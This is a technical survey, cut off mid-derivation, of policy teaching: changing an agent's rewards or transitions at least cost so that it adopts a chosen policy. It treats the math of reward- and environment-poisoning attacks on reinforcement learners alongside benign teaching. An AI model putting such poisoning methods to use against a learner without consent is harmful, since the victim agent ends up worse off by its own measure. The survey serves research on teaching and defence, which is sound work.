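# Changing rewards at the least cost so that an agent adopts a chosen policy

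## What is the problem, and how does it differ from ordinary reward shaping?

Policy teaching is the problem of changing an agent's rewards so that the agent, still acting in its own interest, adopts a course of behaviour chosen by someone else, called the designer. The designer cannot give the agent orders or rebuild it, and can only change its rewards. Every change has a cost, so the task is to find the least costly change that works. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents collecting reward over time, and closely related problems are studied in economics.

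*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) introduced the problem with the example of a teacher who has a limited number of gold stars and a student who is careless with homework. The teacher wants the student to develop better study habits but cannot impose them, so she must decide which achievements should earn a star. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), a planner wants to keep walkers off the grass. In the paper's simulation, a walker receives a reward of 10 for each step on grass, −1 for a step on an ordinary square, and 50 for reaching a goal. Under these rewards, the walker crosses the grass. The planner could make the grass less attractive or the path more attractive, and wants to change the original rewards as little as possible.

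### States, actions and what they are worth

Nearly all work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the squares of the park), a set of actions (the directions one can walk), transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

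The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away has a discounted value of about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards:

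$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s')).$$

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, where the Q-values assume that the agent keeps following that policy.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal policy is to always stay, which yields a total discounted reward of 10, so $Q(\text{stay}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Moving once and then always staying gives $Q(\text{move}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The states are symmetric, so these values are the same in both.

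The designer wants the agent to move in every state, going back and forth between A and B forever. Under the original rewards, this target policy earns nothing, which is 10 less than staying. But each single decision to move reduces the agent's return by only 1. The designer has to overcome only this smaller loss, because the agent will collect any reward for moving each time it moves.

One more quantity will matter, the occupancy of a state: the discounted share of its time that a policy spends there. Banihashem and colleagues define it as

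$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}[s_t = s]\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t=s]$ equals 1 when the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. An agent that starts in A and always stays has occupancy 1 in A and 0 in B. One that starts in A and always moves has about 0.53 in A and 0.47 in B; A gets slightly more because it comes first and early steps count for more. Weighting each reward by the occupancy of its state gives the score of a policy, $\rho^{\pi,R} = \sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$, which is just its expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Always staying scores 1 and always moving scores 0.

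*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) drops discounting and studies agents that maximize their long-run average reward, which suits cyclic tasks such as managing an inventory. Occupancy then means the long-run share of time spent in each state, which is exactly one half for each state if the agent always moves.

### The two-level problem

Write $\bar R$ for the original rewards, $R$ for the new ones and $\pi^{\dagger}$ for the target policy. In its basic form the designer's problem is

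$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \{\pi^{\dagger}\}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \rho^{\pi,R}.$$

Among all reward functions that make the target policy the agent's single best choice, the designer wants the one closest to the original. This is a bilevel problem because its constraint contains another optimization problem, which the agent solves. The designer picks $R$, the agent then picks $\pi$, and the designer can influence $\pi$ only through $R$.

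The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in several ways. Banihashem and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate the changes on a few rewards, as Ma and colleagues point out. A third option is to count only the largest change. Rakhsha and colleagues find this measure natural when the designer alters the rewards once, before the agent plans, but prefer a running total when the designer intercepts the rewards of an agent that is still learning.

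The distance can also have different meanings. Banihashem and colleagues interpret it as either the extra incentives that a principal provides or the visibility of tampering that is meant to go unnoticed. The first interpretation is a little loose, because a norm counts every altered reward, including those the agent never collects, whereas a principal who pays for good behaviour pays only for what the agent does. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) instead defines the cost as the expected discounted sum of incentives when the agent follows the target policy from a given state.

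The constraint needs some repair before anyone can solve the problem. If the target policy merely ties with another, the agent may pick the other, so the designer wants it to be strictly better. But "strictly better" has no cheapest version. In the two-state example the designer could make moving better than staying by 0.1, or more cheaply by 0.01, or more cheaply still by 0.001, and at the end of that sequence lies a tie. The usual remedy is a margin $\varepsilon > 0$ by which the target policy has to win. Ma and colleagues impose it on Q-values, state by state:

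$$Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \neq \pi^{\dagger}(s).$$

Rakhsha and colleagues instead require the average reward of the target policy to exceed that of every other policy by $\varepsilon$. The two margins are not interchangeable, because a shortfall of 0.1 in an action's Q-value barely changes the average reward if the agent rarely visits that state.

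States that the agent never visits cause a further difficulty. Rewards there cannot affect the score, so policies that differ only in those states will tie whatever the designer does. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every policy reaches every state. Banihashem and colleagues instead require the agent to follow the target policy only in the states that the target visits. Their agent may choose any deterministic policy whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and all of those policies must agree with the target wherever $\mu^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s) > 0$. The walker, for example, may do anything on a square that the prescribed route never touches.

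### Shaping speeds up learning and leaves the policy alone

Reward shaping, the older and better-known practice, also adds artificial rewards, but its purpose is to speed up learning. A learner that is rewarded only at the end of a long task may explore for a very long time before finding that reward, and small rewards along the way can guide it there. If they are chosen carelessly, they can also lead it to a policy that collects the small rewards but does the task badly. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that cannot cause this problem. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$.

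The reason it is safe takes one line of algebra. Along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted additions are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total depends on where the agent starts and on nothing that it does afterwards. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and so the best one remains the best.

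Ma and colleagues tried this on the two-state example, using each state's optimal value, 10, as its potential. This adds $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ to the reward for every transition.

| Action (in either state) | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | −1 | −1 |

The agent still stays, by the same gap of 1, but shaping makes planning faster. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with all Q-values at zero and recomputes them from the rewards until they settle. This takes one sweep with the shaped rewards, whereas the original rewards require 44 sweeps to bring the value of staying within 0.1 of 10.

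Policy teaching differs from potential-based shaping in the direction of the reward change, not necessarily its size. In the example, shaping changed all four rewards by 1, a Euclidean distance of 2. A change of the same size, with the signs arranged differently, makes moving better than staying by a margin of 1. Potential-based shaping can only change rewards in directions that leave the agent's choice the same, so a designer who wants a different policy has to use a change outside those directions.

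Most research on reward design either keeps the optimal policy unchanged, as shaping does, or has no original rewards to respect. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has an expert who already knows the optimal policy design rewards that help the agent learn it faster, and lists invariance, meaning that the optimal behaviour doesn't change, among the properties such rewards should have. In *RDA* (2026), the designer starts from an instruction, such as a text or a video, and looks for a reward function that leads a learning algorithm to a policy that scores well against that instruction. This formulation has no term for the cost of changing rewards. In policy teaching, the original rewards already exist, as a student's tastes or as the records in a data set, and departing from them has a cost.

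### How the problem developed

Zhang and Parkes wrote two papers in 2008 on different versions of the problem. In the gold-star paper, the designer has a spending limit and looks for the attainable policy that serves the designer best, which they proved to be computationally hard. In the other, the designer already has a particular policy in mind and finds the least costly incentives by solving a linear program, which computers do routinely. The program's constraints come from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out which rewards would make an observed behaviour optimal, which Zhang and Parkes applied to behaviour that had not yet been observed.

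Economists had long studied a similar problem in principal-agent theory, in which an employer, for example, writes a contract to align an employee's interests with the firm's. The central difficulty there is that the employer cannot see what the employee does. Zhang and Parkes assume that the designer can see what the agent does. The difficulty in their problem comes from the sequence of decisions and, often, from the agent's unknown preferences. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) continued this work. In the same year, *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) extended the problem from rewards to any limited change in an agent's surroundings, such as the layout of a website, the delay on a network link or obstacles in a robot's path. It also identified a mathematical precursor in inverse optimization,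 the problem of finding the smallest change to the costs in an optimization problem that makes a given solution the best one.

Ten years later, researchers returned to the problem as a security threat. Ma and colleagues considered an attacker who edits the rewards in a learner's training data, and formulated the attack as a bilevel problem of the kind above. Rakhsha and colleagues extended it to average rewards and to tampering with the transitions. Banihashem and colleagues then returned to teaching, using the attackers' mathematics for a designer who rules out certain actions and accepts any policy that avoids them. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) reintroduced the budget, with a principal who has limited funds and adjusts an agent's rewards to improve the principal's own return. "Shaping" in that title does not have its 1999 meaning. Most recently, *When Can You Poison Rewards?*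 (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave a test for whether an attacker can bring about a given policy at low cost in a class of MDPs with a linear structure.

### Teacher and attacker

Rakhsha and colleagues list the gold-star paper among existing works on poisoning attacks, and note that a poisoning attack is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. The bilevel problem includes the original rewards, a target policy and a way of measuring cost, but not whether the target is good for the agent. Good intentions don't reliably distinguish teaching from attacks either, since one of the designers in the 2008 paper is a firm that offers discounts to make a consumer buy.

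Consent separates the cases better, and we can calculate its consequences. Suppose an attacker falsifies the training data of the two-state agent so that moving appears to give a reward of 1 and staying 0. The agent moves forever and estimates the value of doing so at 10, but actually collects nothing. Now suppose a designer openly adds a reward for each move and takes nothing away. Staying forever is still available and still worth 10, so an agent that switches to moving must be getting more than 10 for it. In general, under the incentives of Zhang and Parkes, who permit no punishments, an agent that responds optimally to added rewards cannot end up worse off than before by its own measure, whereas an agent whose rewards somebody has misreported can.

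The attacker in this literature usually knows more than a teacher does. In Ma and colleagues, the attacker has the whole training set and knows how the learner will use it to estimate its environment. In Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions, though not the agent's algorithm. A teacher can watch what a student does but cannot look up what the student values, and many different sets of preferences are consistent with the same behaviour. Even knowing the order of the student's preferences would not be enough, because the incentive has to match their strength; Zhang and Parkes observe, for example, that taking five dollars off the price of a car will not sell it.

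## Can every policy be induced by changing rewards alone?

Suppose for now that the designer knows the agent's rewards and environment exactly and can change the rewards by any amount. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the designer can set a separate reward for each action in each state, then the designer can make any policy the agent's only optimal policy. This may not be possible if the designer can reward only states, or wants to single out a set of policies instead of one.

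### Working backwards from Q-values

Ma and colleagues work backward from Q-values to prove that changing rewards alone can induce every policy. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the designer can write down a table of Q-values in which the target action has the highest value in each state, then work out which rewards would produce that table.

This works because each reward function has exactly one table of optimal Q-values, and each table belongs to exactly one reward function. The two are linked by the Bellman optimality equation:

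$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

To get from rewards to Q-values, start with any table, put it into the right-hand side and compute a new one. If two people start with different tables, the largest difference between their entries shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ in each round, so both end up with the same table. To get from Q-values to rewards, just move a term to the other side:

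$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Ma and colleagues choose about the simplest table possible, with $\varepsilon$ for the target action in each state and 0 for every other action. The best Q-value is then $\varepsilon$ in every state, so the future is worth $\gamma\varepsilon$ wherever the agent goes next, and the rewards are

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon & \text{if } a = \pi^{\dagger}(s),\\ -\gamma\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

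In the two-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 1, the reward is 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. Moving forever is then worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, and staying once before moving forever is worth $-0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$.

These rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities. They induce the same policy in any environment with these states and actions, so a designer who can overwrite the rewards doesn't need to know how the environment works. Zhang and Parkes mention an even simpler method: give the same positive reward $\varepsilon$ for every target action and zero for any other. These rewards exceed the ones above by the constant $\gamma\varepsilon$, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. For the same reason, a designer who may only increase rewards can still induce any policy with enough money.

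The construction proves that a solution exists but does not minimize the change in rewards. In the two-state example, its rewards are a Euclidean distance of 2.69 from the original rewards, while the smallest change with the same margin is 2.

The construction works for any positive margin $\varepsilon$, so a solution exists whatever the margin, but this cost depends on $\varepsilon$. In the example, the least cost of making moving better than staying by $\varepsilon$ is $1+\varepsilon$.

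Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the answer is also yes for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, assuming that every policy reaches every state.

### Bonuses for being in a state

In their 2008 papers, Zhang and Parkes attach incentives to states. The agent collects a state's bonus whatever it does there, so a bonus can influence an action only through the states the action leads to.

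This makes "always move" impossible in the two-state example. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the bonuses, and let $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ be the values of the two states to an agent that always moves. In A, staying still earns its original reward of 1, and the agent collects $\Delta_A$ either way. Moving is better by the margin only if $\gamma V(B) \ge 1 + \gamma V(A) + \varepsilon$. In B, the same condition holds with the letters exchanged. Since $V(A)-V(B) = (\Delta_A-\Delta_B)/(1+\gamma)$, the two conditions become

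$$\gamma(\Delta_B-\Delta_A) \ge (1+\gamma)(1+\varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma(\Delta_A-\Delta_B) \ge (1+\gamma)(1+\varepsilon).$$

Adding the inequalities gives $0 \ge 2(1+\gamma)(1+\varepsilon)$, which is false. A and B would each have to be worth more than the other. Bonuses on states can still teach the agent to go to B and stay there. With a margin of 1, a bonus of about 1.22 on B is enough.

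Zhang and Parkes give a similar example in which all rewards, including the original ones, depend only on the state, and the target policy is to stay in whichever state the agent is in, A or B. The agent will stay in A only if A is worth at least as much as B, and will stay in B only if B is worth at least as much as A. The two states must therefore be worth the same, which leaves the agent indifferent between staying and moving.

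For larger problems, a computer can look for such contradictions. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, write the conditions as linear inequalities in the bonuses:

$$(P_{\pi^{\dagger}} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi^{\dagger}})^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

$P_{\pi^{\dagger}}$ and $P_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities under the target policy and under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second and third factors together give the value of each state under the target policy. The first factor compares the states that the target action leads to with those that $a$ leads to. The condition applies in every state where $a$ is not the target action. A standard linear programming solver either finds bonuses that satisfy all the inequalities or reports that none exist.

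### Learners that expect quadratic rewards

The agent's model of rewards can also limit which policies the designer can induce. Ma and colleagues study a learner that uses a linear-quadratic regulator, a common method for controlling machines with continuous states, such as position and speed. The next state is $As + Ba$ plus noise, where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the control, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices. The learner models its loss, the negative of its reward, as a quadratic function of state and control. It fits this function to its recorded rewards and computes the best controller for it, which always has the linear form $a = Ks + k$.

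This learner will end up with a linear policy whatever an attacker writes into the record. Not every linear policy is possible, because $K$ has to come from a solution of the Riccati equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for quadratic losses. The target is feasible only if it solves this equation for some loss in the learner's allowed set, which is restricted to losses whose quadratic part penalizes control effort and never favours extreme states.

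For example, suppose the state is one-dimensional, the next state is $s + a$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The Riccati equation gives $K = -0.9X/(r + 0.9X)$, where $r > 0$ is the weight on control effort and $X$ can be any nonnegative number. $K$ therefore lies between −1 and 0. The attacker can make the controller push gently or firmly towards its goal, but cannot make it overshoot the goal ($K < -1$) or push away from it ($K > 0$). The offset $k$ is unrestricted, though, so the attacker can put the goal anywhere.

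Ma and colleagues' experiment changes the goal in this way. A simulated vehicle learns from 400 recorded steps to drive to the origin, and the attack sends it to a point one unit away. $K$ stays almost the same and $k$ changes. The changes to all 400 rewards have a combined Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves. To make sure the target policy was feasible, the researchers obtained it by solving the control problem for a loss centred on the new destination. Other learners, such as those that model rewards as a weighted sum of a few features, have their own limits.

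### Singling out a set of policies

A designer may care about a property that several policies share. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when rewards can make every policy in a set of acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state.

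One of their tasks is to take a different action in each of two states. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, so that the acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Suppose that the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. The value of a policy is then what it earns in the first state plus what it earns in the second, and for any rewards

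$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can express this task. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or the discount factor does not help. The optimal actions in one state do not depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other, so if 12 and 21 are both optimal, 11 and 22 are too. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

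A designer who is satisfied with any one acceptable policy can pick one and use Ma and colleagues' construction. The impossibility matters when the designer wants to let the agent choose among the acceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task with only one acceptable policy, which no reward function can induce by their criterion. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' proof because the two papers use different criteria. Abel and colleagues compare policies only by their value from the starting state, and the task prescribes an action in a state that the agent never reaches. A suitable reward function does exist by Ma and colleagues' criterion, which covers every state.

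Some tasks become possible under a looser standard, in which the acceptable policies need not tie for first place as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If the other three policies tie, the fourth ties with them. Under the looser standard, the designer can give action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in both states.

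Solving a linear program shows whether a given set is expressible and, if it is, gives a suitable reward function. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights measure how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Requirements such as "these two policies are equally good" or "this one is better by $\varepsilon$" are therefore linear in the rewards. The program maximizes $\varepsilon$, and the set is inexpressible if the maximum is zero.

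The program only needs to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. An agent can get from any policy to an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. To reach the optimum from an unacceptable policy, it must therefore pass through a fringe policy that is at least as good as the one it started from. So if every acceptable policy is better than every fringe policy, it is also better than every other unacceptable policy.

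Abel and colleagues ran this test in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike, and was higher under the looser standard.

They also found that the test depends on the designer being able to use any number as a reward. If rewards must come from a fixed list of values, a version of the problem in which the designer ranks pairs of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A single reward function may also fail to express a task across several environments, even if each environment has one that works. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' rewards for a single target policy work under any transitions.

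More memory can remove some of these obstacles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing the state resolves the task with two different actions. For example, if the state records the agent's last action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the next action differs from it.

Another remedy is to use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the weights described above. A single reward function with a pass mark then corresponds to a flat surface that cuts the space in two. It can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the smallest convex region around the acceptable points does not touch the one around the unacceptable points. In the task with two different actions, these regions cross, so a single reward function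 cannot separate the policies.

Miura's solution to that task gives a reward of 1 for each use of action 2 and sets both a lower and an upper limit on the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the acceptable policies have totals of about 4.7 and 5.3, the unacceptable ones have totals of 0 and 10, and the limits are 2 and 8. Enough requirements of this kind can separate any set of deterministic policies from any other, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. However, the agent then has to satisfy limits instead of maximizing a reward.

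Discounted Markov rewards also cannot express some rankings of randomized policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, under these rewards, a tiny change in a policy can change its value only by a tiny amount. Suppose a designer prefers a policy that never risks an inescapable trap to any policy that does, and considers all the risky policies equally bad, however small the risk at each step. Discounted rewards cannot express this ranking, because the value of the risky policies approaches that of the safe one as the risk shrinks to zero. Long-run average rewards can, since an agent that keeps taking even a small risk will eventually fall in and stay there. But average rewards ignore anything that happens only for a limited time.

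### Changing the environment instead

The designer may be able to change more than rewards. In the general framework of Zhang and colleagues, an agent with preferences $\theta$ in an environment $e$ chooses from a set of equally good decisions, $f(\theta,e)$. The designer picks a change from a permitted list, turning $e$ into $e'$. The list determines which decisions are within reach, since a decision must belong to $f(\theta,e')$ for some permitted change. If $f(\theta,e')$ contains several decisions, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent will take the one the designer likes least, which is another way to guard against ties.

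Changing only the transitions sometimes cannot induce the chosen policy. In the two-state example, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0 in both states. An agent that always stays earns 1 at every step wherever the transitions take it, so no change to them will make it move. More generally, Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the attack may fail if all rewards are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, because the average rewards of any two policies are then also within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

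Transitions help when some states are much worse than others. The designer can redirect unwanted actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximize average reward, this works if every unwanted action $a$ that the target does not already beat by enough satisfies

$$\bar R(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - \bar R(s,a) + B(s) - V_{\min} - \delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}) \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,(1+D).$$

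$B(s)$ is the expected value of the next state under the target policy, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest state values. $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under that policy, and $\delta$ is the fraction of each original transition probability that the designer must leave in place. The target action's immediate reward and expected next-state value, compared with the worst state, must be high enough to cover the margin. The margin matters more when travel between states is slow.

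In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) tested attacks that change rewards or transitions on a chain of four states. The agent can go left or right, and the target policy is to always go right. Each action works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. With a discount factor of 0.99, changing the transitions alone was infeasible for margins above 0.75. Changing rewards worked for every margin they tried, up to 1, though the cost rose with the margin.

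A teacher might also change the dynamics during learning. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) describe a teacher that leaves the rewards alone and alters the transitions each time the learner recomputes its policy. Their example is a parent who puts safety wheels on a child's bicycle and gradually raises them. The cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which measures how far one random process departs from another at each step. It compares the learner's behaviour in the altered environment with the target policy in the original one, so it counts both the teacher's changes and the learner's remaining deviations from the target policy.

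In their simulation, a learner on a hilly 4 × 4 grid normally takes the shortest path to a goal. The teacher got it to go around the edge instead, partly by lowering two of the central cells into a hole that would be hard to leave. The learner adopted this route in four rounds of planning, the same number it had needed to find the shortest path without a teacher. The cumulative cost was 7.17, compared with 2.15 when the teacher helped the learner find the shortest path, which took three rounds.

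Rabinovich and colleagues also use a 2 × 2 grid to argue that new dynamics can induce policies that new rewards cannot. The agent has to get from the lower-left cell to the lower-right one by going up, right, then down. With rewards on cells, each cell on the route has to be more attractive than the last, which makes the lower-right cell the most attractive. But that cell is next to the lower-left one, so the agent will go straight there. The argument is correct for rewards on states but not for rewards on actions, which let the designer reward the agent for going up.

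Changing rewards and transitions together can cost much less than changing either alone. Rakhsha and colleagues assign a cost of $C_r$ to each unit of change in a reward and $C_p$ to each unit of change in a transition probability. Lowering a reward reduces the Q-value of an unwanted action by $1/C_r$ per unit of cost. Shifting probability from a state of value $V_{\text{high}}$ to one of value $V_{\text{low}}$ reduces the Q-value by $\gamma(V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}})/(2C_p)$ per unit of cost, where the 2 appears because one probability falls and another rises. In the experiments $C_r$ was 3 and $C_p$ was 1, so shifting probability reduced the Q-value more per unit of cost whenever the two state values differed by more than about 0.67. The saving therefore depends on the values assumed for $C_r$ and $C_p$.

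The combined problem is also harder to solve. When only rewards change, the designer can calculate in advance how often each policy visits each state, and the problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. When transitions change too, the visit frequencies are also unknown, and the equations multiply them by the unknown transition probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues solved these cases approximately and measured the following run times on longer versions of the chain.

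| What the designer may change | 4 states | 30 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 24.73 s | 126.97 s |
| Both | 8.35 s | 64.98 s | 273.20 s |
| Both, off-target only | 0.06 s | 0.34 s | 1.27 s |

In the last row, the designer makes only off-target modifications, which leave the rewards and transitions of the target policy's own actions unchanged. The values of states under the target policy then stay fixed, so the problem becomes convex again and splits into a separate small problem for each unwanted action in each state. This restriction saves time, but in both environments that Rakhsha and colleagues tested, it required much larger changes than the unrestricted combination.

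## How is the cheapest reward change found, and how large must it be?

Ma and colleagues' construction can induce any policy, but usually not at the least cost. Finding the least-cost change by trial and error would be slow, because the designer would have to compute the agent's optimal policy for each candidate reward function and check whether it is the target. Ma and colleagues avoid this by turning the two-level problem into a single convex program, which standard software can solve exactly.

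### Replacing the maximum

The difficulty comes from the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. The value of an action depends on the best action in the next state, and which action is best depends on the rewards that the designer is still choosing. But the designer already knows which action has to be best in the end, namely the target action. Ma and colleagues therefore put the target action in place of the maximum:

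$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{R,\,Q}\quad & \lVert R-\bar R\rVert\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,Q(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s')) && \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,\\
& Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon && \text{for every } s \text{ and } a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The equations compute the Q-values of the target policy, and the inequalities require the target action to be the best one in every state by at least $\varepsilon$. When the inequalities hold, the target action attains the maximum, so the maximum can be replaced with that action's Q-value. This turns the agent's optimization problem into a set of linear constraints on $R$ and $Q$. With 100 states and two actions, there are 200 equations and 100 inequalities.

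In Ma and colleagues' version, the designer edits a record of past experience instead of a reward function. The learner estimates $R(s,a)$ by averaging the recorded rewards for taking action $a$ in state $s$. This average is linear in the recorded rewards, so the program stays convex.

The same idea works for the learner with quadratic rewards that steers a vehicle. Its Riccati equation multiplies unknown matrices together, but inserting the target controller $K^{\dagger}$ turns it into $X = \gamma A^{\top}X(A+BK^{\dagger}) + Q$, where $Q$ now stands for the part of the loss that depends on the state. This equation is linear in the unknowns $X$ and $Q$. However, the learner fits its loss function subject to restrictions, which puts another optimization problem inside the designer's constraints. Ma and colleagues instead compute the fit without the restrictions and accept only attacks whose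 fitted loss satisfies them anyway. This makes the problem convex but excludes some attacks that would have worked, so the attack they find may change the rewards more than necessary.

### The same program in other fields

In 2008, Zhang and Parkes presented a linear program that minimizes the expected payment of bonuses for being in particular states. The target policy determines how much time the agent will spend in each state, so the expected payment is a weighted sum of the bonuses with known weights. Zhang and colleagues followed with another linear program in 2009.

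The problem is also a case of inverse optimization. In their survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021), Chan, Mahmood and Zhu give a program for MDPs, which they credit to Erkin and colleagues (2010). This program is nearly identical to the one above but has no margin, so the target policy may tie with others. They also note that an inverse linear problem is a linear program if the designer measures the change by its sum or by its largest entry. Policy teaching is also a linear program under either measure, because its constraints are linear.

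Chan and colleagues distinguish two uses of these programs. In design, someone sets prices or incentives to bring about a chosen decision. In estimation, an observer sees a decision and infers the preferences behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning is estimation applied to sequences of decisions, though it developed in parallel with inverse optimization, with little exchange between the two. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates inverse reinforcement learning as a convex program with linear Bellman constraints, much like the one above, but lets the solution violate the constraints at a penalty. An observer needs this leeway because a simple reward function may not explain everything a person does, but a designer who wants the agent to adopt the whole target policy cannot allow such violations.

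Some researchers maximize the margin instead of minimizing the reward change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do this for a learner in a linear MDP, keeping the rewards on the target policy's path fixed.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning also provides a formula for every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it for tasks of fixed length. For discounted tasks, and with a margin, it reads

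$$R(s,a) = \Big[V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big] - G(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the target policy, and it can be any number for each state. $G(s,a)$ is the amount by which the value of action $a$ falls short of $V(s)$. It is zero for the target action and at least $\varepsilon$ for every other action. The value of taking action $a$ is therefore $Q(s,a) = V(s)-G(s,a)$, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ gives the reward.

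*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) notes that the term in square brackets is a potential-based shaping reward. This term has no effect on which policy is best, which depends only on $G$. But the choice of $V$ affects how close the new rewards are to the original ones, so finding the cheapest change is largely a matter of finding the right $V$.

### Solving the two-state example

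In the two-state example, staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the designer wants the agent to move in both states. Let the margin be 1. In state A, moving has to be worth at least 1 more than staying once and then moving forever:

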